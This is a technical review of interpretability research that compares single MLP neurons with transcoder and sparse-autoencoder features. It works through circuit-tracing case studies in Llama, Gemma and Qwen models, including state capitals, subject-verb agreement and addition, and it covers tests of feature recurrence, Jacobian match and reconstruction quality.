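Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the groups have roughly the roles their names suggest. The match with the steps found in Claude is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their labels. Even so, some of the labels fit their group only loosely. The "Dallas" group consists of one neuron labelled mainly as Houston and another labelled as various places in Texas. The other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit, have no stated role.

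One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Its label is the word "is" in text about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions, and in most cases this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the neuron helps with the step from state to capital. But every prompt asked for a capital, so the experiment couldn't reveal any other function the neuron might have.

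*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests whether editing neurons has side effects. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and rejected its answers until its replies expressed distress, then traced neurons linked to this behaviour. A language model picked out 41 that seemed related to emotion, based on the texts that activate them and the words they promote. Multiplying those neurons' output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations with a distress rating of at least 5 out of 10 from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, stayed the same. The edit therefore did no broad damage, but benchmarks like these would reveal little about whether the model had become worse at, say, writing an apology.

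### Labels that seem unrelated to the task

The neurons in the subject-verb agreement circuit are harder to interpret from their labels. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and concluded that its neurons were relevant to the task, but many of the automatic labels seem unrelated to it. For example, one high-scoring neuron has a label about production processes in the chemical industry, and another has a label about the word "Times".

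For a few important neurons, the researchers also read the examples that activated them most strongly themselves. The table compares their conclusions with the labels. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign has its own label.

| Neuron | Automatic label | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
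| Layer 19, 12056, positive | The token "podem" | Plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese |
| Layer 17, 4140, positive | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 30, 13476, positive | Names of scholars | The end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" |

In these cases the label seems to miss the pattern. "Podem" is a plural verb form, Portuguese for "they can". Two scholars joined by "and" take a plural verb, which would explain why a neuron that responds to their names matters for subject-verb agreement.

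A label that looks irrelevant therefore doesn't prove that the neuron is polysemantic, since the label may be poor. But the researchers knew the task when they read the examples, which makes it easier to see a pattern involving number in a mixed set of texts. A stricter test would have someone describe the neurons without knowing which circuit they came from.

### Neurons that add numbers

In arithmetic, researchers can try every input in a range and compare a neuron's behaviour with exact properties of the answer. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each recognise a simple numerical pattern and promote matching answers.

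Arora and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron in the circuits, they measured how well its attribution score separated sums ending in a given digit from the rest. The measure is the chance that a random sum ending in that digit gives the neuron a higher score than a random sum that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

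| Neuron | Final digit of the sum | Separation | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 10677, negative | 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| Layer 21, 7106, positive | 6 | 0.981 | The word "and" in lists |
| Layer 23, 9990, negative | 7 | 0.997 | Numerical data and dollar signs |
| Layer 28, 10436, negative | 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 and 1797 |

The researchers found a strong neuron for each of the ten digits. Searching many neurons could turn up matches by chance, so they repeated the search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. Remainders unrelated to the decimal system, such as those after division by 3 or 7, gave values between 0.4 and 0.6. The only clear matches were one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, and both properties depend on the final digit. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the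 sum instead.

The labels generally don't mention these roles. The last one in the table comes closest, since 2017 and 1797 both end in 7, so "numbers ending in 7" might describe the neuron's behaviour in both history texts and arithmetic. It is harder to see what lists with "and" have in common with sums that end in 1, and nobody would have guessed that neuron's role in addition from its label. The neuron may have two unrelated roles, or both may be cases of a pattern that nobody has identified.

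Feucht and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that they traced addition in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. The neurons' outputs follow repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a pattern with a period of 10 is the same for 7, 17 and 27, so it identifies the final digit. These neurons are easier to understand together than one at a time, because a single repeating pattern can't specify a number but several can narrow it down.

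### Describing groups automatically

In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the grouping they had done by hand for the Texas circuit and added automatic descriptions of the groups. They argue that a neuron's strongest activating examples, the usual evidence, put too much weight on the token where the neuron is active. In a sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained activation well only in the first three layers.

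ADAG instead describes each neuron by what activates it on the task prompts and what it does to the output. Let n be the neuron's activation, xᵢ the vector for token i, and yⱼ the logit of a possible answer j:

input(i) = xᵢ · ∂n/∂xᵢ

output(j) = n × ∂yⱼ/∂n

The input profile estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output profile estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

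similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

This value is high only if both a and b are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so b is negative. Their similarity is 0, so they tend to end up in different groups. If they shared a group, their effects would cancel when a researcher steered it. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons with a standard algorithm. The researcher still chooses the number of groups.

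One language model then writes descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. Another predicts the profiles from each description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles, and ADAG keeps the highest-scoring description.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a person's on eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit. For inputs, the average score was 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for a human expert. For outputs, it was 0.812 for the model and 0.648 for the expert. The model had an advantage because the researchers took the best of its 20 attempts at each description. A language model also did the scoring, and it might work better with another model's wording.

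They then ran the whole process on the capitals questions with 64 groups. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Setting a group described as "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing a group described as "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects fit the descriptions. Ablating most of the other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answers, so this test gives little evidence about whether their descriptions are right.

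ADAG makes a circuit much shorter to read without assuming that each neuron has one meaning. But its profiles come from the task prompts, so a good score shows that a description fits the neurons' roles on those prompts, not what the neurons do on other text.

### Neurons and learned features side by side

To find out whether neurons are generally harder to understand than learned features, researchers have to compare the two on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues' human ratings don't answer this question, because their "neurons" came from outside the MLP's hidden layer. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used hidden-layer neurons in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 50 random units of each type from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. One of the researchers read the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly and judged whether the unit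 responded to a surface pattern, such as a particular word, or a broader concept, such as a topic or sentiment.

Ye and colleagues also ran an automatic test in which a language model summarised a unit's activations and then predicted where the unit would be active in new text. A perfect prediction scores 1.

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
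| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 0.710 |
| Neurons, counting only the ten most active at each token | 9 | 9 | 32 | 0.772 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 | 0.782 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 | 0.790 |
| Neurons in an untrained network | – | – | – | 0.679 |

The human reader found no clear pattern in about 70% of the neurons and about 70% of the SAE features. Transcoder features were easier to interpret, although most of their advantage came from surface patterns. With 50 units of each type and only one reader, small differences mean little.

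The reader didn't know where each unit came from, but could often guess. In a separate exercise with the same units, the reader correctly identified 86% of the plain neurons, because their activations tended to be small and variable, but only 28% of the neurons from the version restricted to the ten most active at each token. Random guessing among the four types would get about 25% right, so the ratings of the restricted neurons are less open to bias.

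As a baseline for the automatic scores, neurons in an untrained network scored 0.679, so the score of 0.710 for ordinary neurons is a small improvement. Counting only the strongest activations closes most of the gap with SAE features. Ye and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, where doing this raised the neurons' score from 0.751 to 0.807, compared with 0.817 for SAE features. A neuron's strong activations seem to be easier to describe than its activity as a whole.

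### A sorting test

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this difference directly in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In each trial, a language model gets ten short texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then picks which unit a new text belongs to. Each version of the test has 500 trials, and guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers chose the ten texts in two ways. They either took the texts with the highest activations, or ranked the texts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and took one from each. Neurons and transcoder features did about equally well on the texts with the highest activations, but neurons did noticeably worse over the wider range.

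Even the wider range leaves out weak activations, because a text counted only if the neuron was among the most active in its layer at that token. Polysemantic neurons can also pass the test. If one neuron responds to dates and web addresses and the other to animals and colours, the language model can sort a new text about horses correctly even though neither neuron has a single meaning. Good results at the top of the range therefore show that a neuron's activating texts are distinctive, but they don't show that one description covers them all.

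These results mean that how well people can understand a neuron in a circuit depends on how active it is on the prompt. A search selects neurons for their effect on the output, and a moderately active neuron can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. The examples that activate it most strongly may then show a different meaning from the one the circuit uses. Before relying on a neuron's label, a researcher could check where its activation on the prompt falls within its usual range.

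### Splitting a neuron into simpler parts

Some apparent polysemanticity disappears if researchers treat positive and negative activations as separate units. A gated neuron multiplies Swish of its gate side by its up side, which gives four cases:

| Gate side | Up side | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

A neuron activates strongly only when its gate side is positive, and the sign of its up side then determines the sign of the activation. Inputs that produce large positive activations point roughly along the sum of the neuron's gate and up weights, while inputs that produce large negative activations point roughly along the gate weights minus the up weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that these two directions are almost perpendicular, so positive and negative activations can come from unrelated things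 in the input. Their effects are still linked, because the neuron writes the same direction to the residual stream in both cases, with opposite signs.

For example, one of the addition neurons, neuron 10436 in layer 28, has negative activations that matter for sums ending in 7 and positive activations that are associated, less cleanly, with sums ending in 6. A single label for the neuron would mix the two. Recording signs also helps distinguish features B and C in the earlier toy model, since they used the same two neurons and differed only in the sign of one. Splitting neurons by sign doubles the number of units, from 10,240 to 20,480 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, but requires no training. It helps much less with ungated neurons like those in Pythia, whose activations hardly ever fall far below zero.

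Researchers can also split a neuron's activations by strength and interpret only the high ones, but this leaves out much of the layer's output. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons at each token, those neurons reproduced 16% of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Variance isn't the same as influence on a behaviour, so a circuit might need less of the output than these figures suggest, but researchers can't assume that it needs only the activations they can interpret.

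Some neurons still have several meanings after both splits. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three of the neurons active in layer 22 have these meanings on their positive side:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to words such as "transparent" and "visible".
- Neuron 7405 responds to various colours and to the word "colour".
- Neuron 10102 responds to "red" and similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

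The three neurons have "red" in common, though none of them means "red" alone. A person who looks at them together can work out the concept, but would probably call each one polysemantic after looking at it separately.

The other active neurons may therefore show which of a neuron's meanings applies. To test this, the researchers took 50 random neurons and, for each one, grouped up to 4,096 texts that strongly activated it according to which other neurons were also active. A language model could reliably tell the groups apart and could often match a group to the neurons most closely associated with it. However, texts about different subjects activate different neurons anyway, so distinct groups would appear even if the original neuron responded to some general property that all the texts share.

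## Do learned features capture anything that neurons miss?

A transcoder is worth training only if its features capture something that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many of a transcoder's most active features are close copies of single neurons. The remaining features reconstruct more of the MLP's output, and some represent concepts that no single neuron does. It is less clear whether the model uses those features as units.

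### Features that copy a neuron

A transcoder feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector. A gated neuron has one output vector but two input vectors, so the researchers had to combine the input vectors before they could compare the two kinds of unit. Let g and u be the values of the neuron's gate side and up side. When g is large and positive, the activation is roughly g × u, and its gradient with respect to the input is:

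gradient ≈ u · w_gate + g · w_up

If g and u are both 3, the gradient is 3(w_up + w_gate). If u is −3 instead, it is 3(w_up − w_gate). A neuron therefore has two effective encoders, w_up + w_gate for positive activations and w_up − w_gate for negative ones.

A feature counts as a neuron feature if it passes two tests against the same neuron:

cos(feature's encoder, w_up ± w_gate) > 0.7

cos(feature's decoder, ± w_down) > 0.7

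Here w_down is the neuron's output vector. Some of the analyses use a threshold of 0.6 instead. Such matches are very unlikely to occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, vectors have 2,560 entries and each layer has 10,240 neurons, which makes 20,480 possible matches counting both signs of each output vector. A random vector's best match among that many others would usually have a cosine below 0.1. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so some neuron features are loose copies.

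The copies also activate where their neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron and measured how well that neuron's activation separated the tokens where the feature was active from the rest. The median score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was about 0.98 or higher when the encoder similarity was also above 0.7, and below 0.7 otherwise. A neuron feature typically activates only about a third as often as its neuron, so it may respond to a narrower range of text.

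### Where neuron features appear

The table covers 13 public transcoders and uses the 0.7 threshold. The "small" Gemma 3 transcoders have roughly 45 active features per token, and the "big" ones have about 150.

| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, small | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
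| Gemma 3 1B, big | 6.7% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B, small | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, big | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, small | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B, small | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |
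| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they activate more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of the layers, they account for over half of the active features in seven of the 13 transcoders.

In the small Gemma 3 transcoders, the share of dictionary features that copy neurons rises with model size, mostly because larger models have more neurons to copy. Each dictionary has about 262,000 features. If every neuron had one copy for each sign, the copies would fill 5% of the dictionary in the 1B model and 16% in the 27B model, close to the measured 3.6% and 17.7%. The copies' share of active features does not rise steadily across the table, but it does rise from 58% to 83% at the layer two thirds of the way through each model, using the 0.6 threshold.

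Neuron features are also common in circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski built up to 200 attribution graphs for each of nine transcoders. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in every case except Llama 3.2 1B (just under 40%). In the first third of the layers, they made up at most about a third of the feature nodes.

The difference between early and late layers grew when the researchers kept only the most influential nodes. When they reduced the Gemma 3 4B graphs from 100 features per token to 10, the share of neuron features stayed at 60% in late layers but fell from 25% to 13% in early ones. A search over late layers will therefore often find nearly the same units whether it uses neurons or transcoder features, while in early layers the most influential features are mostly not copies of single neurons.

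These are all dense base models, which use all their neurons on every token and haven't been trained further to act as assistants. The shares could differ in other models.

### Does a feature respond to changes as the MLP does?

A transcoder can give the right output for the wrong reason. One way to check is to change the input slightly and see whether the transcoder's output changes in the same way as the MLP's. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that describes these changes. Each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate, so for a tiny change δ in the input:

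MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + Jδ

The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, the product of its decoder d and its encoder e:

J_transcoder = Σ d eᵀ

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians by treating each matrix as a single list of numbers and calculating the cosine between the lists. The table gives approximate results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features included in the sum | Cosine with the MLP's Jacobian |
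|---|---|
| All active features | 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | 0.3 |
| All other features | 0.05 |

The other features therefore add almost nothing to the match. The researchers found the same pattern in the late layers of six Gemma 3 transcoders. Keeping an equal number of the most active neurons, which requires no training, matched the MLP better than the transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2.

This test favours neuron features because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. A feature that merges several neurons would score poorly even if it merged the right ones. Suppose n neurons are equally active, their encoders are orthogonal to one another, and so are their decoders. A single feature whose encoder is the sum of their encoders and whose decoder is the sum of their decoders has a cosine of 1/√n with the true Jacobian, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.25 for 16.

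The lower score reflects a real error. If an experimenter changes only the direction that one neuron reads, only that neuron's output should change, but the merged feature changes the outputs of all n. However, if the neurons always activate together on ordinary text, the merged feature could still summarize their behavior there well. The Jacobian also covers only tiny changes, whereas circuit experiments often remove a unit completely.

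The researchers made larger changes in one case, involving the 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition. In one transcoder, they found 87 features that write to the same small set of directions as those neurons. Of these features, 63 had decoders that closely matched a neuron, and the other 24 had decoders that were less similar. They subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output and measured accuracy on addition.

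| Features removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less similar to neurons | No noticeable change |
| The 63 most similar to neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 less similar features as artifacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 features therefore seem to carry part of the signal, which the model can do without only while the rest is intact.

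### Does the same feature appear after retraining?

If a feature is part of the model, a second dictionary trained on the same data should also contain it. Researchers test this by changing the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained with different random seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in just one run. Many unshared features were easy to describe, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

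Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same test to pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of the most active features at each token, in this case 64.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
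| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger increased the number of recurring features by only slightly more than a factor of two. Even the largest transcoder had only about as many recurring features as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron once for each sign. In two TopK SAEs trained on the MLP's output, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the other features.

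But the result was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without being copies of neurons. The researchers do not explain these features. JumpReLU is a major exception because most of the public transcoders in their survey use it.

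A feature that fails to recur across runs is not necessarily noise. Suppose a model stores information in three dimensions, and one run produces three perpendicular features that span them. Another run might produce features along different axes, one of them at an equal angle to all three original features. Its cosine similarity with each would be 0.58, too low to count as a match, even though both runs found the same three-dimensional space.

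Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in almost every run and 10% in almost none. Removing the unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same set of directions as those from another.

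They then tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, even though they came from real structure in the data. Nobody has yet shown whether the unstable features of transcoders also share a stable set of directions. If they do, a circuit search could treat the whole set as a unit, but it shouldn't rely on any single feature in it.

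Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score well, but far fewer features recurred. Recurrence is therefore a useful check on whether a feature reflects what the model has learned.

### How far has a feature moved from its random start?

Each encoder begins as a random vector, and training turns it in a useful direction. The cosine between its starting and trained vectors measures how much of the random start remains. A cosine near 1 means the encoder has barely turned, and a cosine near 0 means its direction no longer depends on where it started.

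In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the median similarity between a feature's direction and its random starting direction was near 0 for features that matched a neuron and 0.48 for the others. Many of the others therefore still point partly in a random direction, which would also explain why different seeds produce different features. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features had turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

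The number of neuron features in a transcoder also depends partly on how its encoders are initialized. When the encoders started at slightly altered neuron directions, 92% of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start.

These results don't show that any one type of transcoder fails all three tests. The Jacobian results come from JumpReLU transcoders, but the evidence about recurrence and random starts is strong only for TopK transcoders.

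### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at reproducing the MLP's output with few active units. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always predicting the average output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, between 32 and 128 per layer, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, so it was worse than guessing the average. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output:

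corrected output = W × (output of the kept neurons) + b

After this correction, the model's predictions were closer in KL divergence to the original model's than with transcoders, but transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output much better. The same pattern appeared in several models. Adding a direct path from the layer's input to its output further improved the neurons' reconstruction but didn't improve the predictions.

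The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of the MLP's output equally. Suppose the output has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, and the next-token prediction depends only on the second. A replacement that reproduces only the first coordinate leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but loses the information that determines the prediction. A replacement that reproduces only the second leaves 99% unexplained but leaves the prediction unchanged.

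This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour. But some of the neurons' advantage may come from extra training. The researchers trained the linear correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, and they don't describe any similar training for the transcoders. The correction was small, with about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder.

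Different units can also reconstruct a layer well. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained smaller MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with an eighth as many neurons as the original layer reproduced about 85% of the variance, although fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

Attribution graphs give a more mixed result. The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's answer that the graph traces through its units to the words of the prompt, rather than to unexplained errors. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Keeping every neuron would give a perfect score of 1, so Gemma Scope's advantage is that it explains more with few units. Its median score fell from 0.62 in the 1B model to 0.49 in the 27B model, where about half of the influence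 came from errors.

### Word pairs

Learned features most clearly outperform neurons at recognising two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common pairs such as "social security". For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the unit that best distinguished the phrase from either word without the other. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated this unit.

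| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron scored 0.891 on distinguishing the phrase, and the best transcoder feature scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect. With eight units each, neurons scored 0.991 and transcoder features scored 0.996. A few neurons together can therefore identify a phrase, as Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security", but no single neuron responds mainly to it. The transcoder has a separate unit for the phrase, so one node can represent it in a circuit.

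Results on the strongest-example check depend heavily on the type of transcoder. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained to reconstruct the output from smaller parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. A similar transcoder trained without the smaller-parts objective distinguished the phrases about equally well, but its features passed the strongest-example check for only 2.6% of the phrases.

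The last row of the table comes from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 routed experts, which are small MLPs with 704 neurons each, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The experts in a layer have about 90,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Having more neurons may allow more of them to specialise in rare phrases, although the two models also differ in other ways.

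Neurons did better on broader concepts. The researchers used 113 classification tasks, covering topics such as sentiment, programming languages and toxic text, and chose the single best unit for each task. Neurons had the higher average score in all nine comparisons with transcoders, by 0.03 to 0.07. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this set of tasks was the most reliable of the SAE quality measures it audited, though it didn't distinguish similar SAEs well. The result doesn't show that the chosen neurons represent the concepts, because a neuron can be a good predictor on a task's examples and respond most strongly to something else.

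### Several neurons in one feature

Learned features can also combine neurons that are hard to read separately. The earlier example was Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red", where three active neurons had "red" in common but also responded to other words. In one TopK transcoder, two features responded to "red" much more specifically. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors closely matched the decoder of one of them:

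feature ≈ 0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

The cosine between the feature and this sum was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Neurons 5039 and 7405 have the largest weights, and their combination isolates the meaning they share. A circuit that uses the feature needs one node with a clear description instead of several ambiguous ones.

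This is a single prompt, and Gemma Scope's features in the same circuit were instead copies of the individual neurons. One of those features also mixed "red" with "transparent". Across whole dictionaries, however, features usually activate together with neurons that resemble them. When a feature was active, the neuron closest to it was among the 128 most active in the layer about 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among those 128 about 75% of the time. Combinations of a few neurons may therefore be common, though this alone doesn't show that they function as units in the model.

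### Features that write to several layers

Most of this evidence concerns transcoders that imitate one layer at a time. A cross-layer feature, which can write to many layers, could represent a computation that no neuron performs alone. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron's (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models). They suspect that these cross-layer connections don't reflect the original model. But a feature that correctly merged neurons from several layers might not resemble any one of them either.

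Goodfire compared cross-layer features with the neurons that GPT-2 small is known to use for the greater-than task. Given a start year, those neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The team trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and examined the most influential ones for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

One seemingly ideal feature activated on later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals, but its effect on the answer hardly depended on the start year. It promoted most endings above 12, especially those above 60, so it could favour 62 even when the start year ended in 90. Another feature had an effect only for start years ending in 06 to 14. The features were therefore interpretable but divided the task differently from the neurons. The team measured each feature's effect separately, so several features together might still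 make the correct comparison.

### Can either kind of unit isolate a variable?

Another way to judge units is to propose an algorithm and test whether they contain one of its variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in its benchmark. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by computing a carry of 1. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If a set of units represents the carry, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

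The researchers trained masks to select either residual stream coordinates or SAE features. They also tested directions they trained to represent each variable. The table gives scores averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variable | Coordinates | SAE features | Directions trained for the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | 47 | 38 | 54 |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | 69 | 55 | 74 |
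| Letter of the right answer, easy science questions | 85 | 74 | 88 |
| Continent of a city | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Language of a city | 58 | 55 | 63 |

Coordinates scored higher than SAE features on every variable here and in all eight comparisons in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than "neurons", but they use that word for any coordinate of a hidden vector and didn't test neurons in the strict sense. A method doesn't score higher for using fewer units, so this result is compatible with Marks and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits need far fewer SAE features than coordinates.

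The trained directions usually scored highest, which suggests that the SAEs missed useful directions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition on the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions to find the variables. Some variables may therefore not correspond to any fixed set of directions, in which case neither neurons nor SAE features would isolate them completely.

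## Is there an alternative to both single neurons and learned features?

Researchers have tried alternatives to single neurons and learned features, which both describe the activations of a trained model. They have trained models whose neurons make better units, treated groups of neurons as circuit nodes, and divided a model's weights instead of its activations.

### Training models with simpler neurons

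An early attempt changed the MLP's nonlinearity. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(z) = z ⊙ softmax(z)

Neurons with large inputs then suppress the others. Three neurons with inputs of 3, 1 and 0 output about 2.5, 0.1 and 0, but three neurons with inputs of 1 each output only 0.33 each. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore produces a weak output, which favors concentrating it in a few.

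The summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the researchers found that SoLU may also hide other features, making some that were already hard to interpret even harder, so a circuit that depended on those features would be no easier to interpret.

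In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

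Sparse weights also make the residual stream's coordinates meaningful, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many and exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues therefore used individual stream coordinates as nodes, along with neurons and the coordinates inside attention heads. Their edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with every other node mean-ablated. Learning the masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient-based scores.

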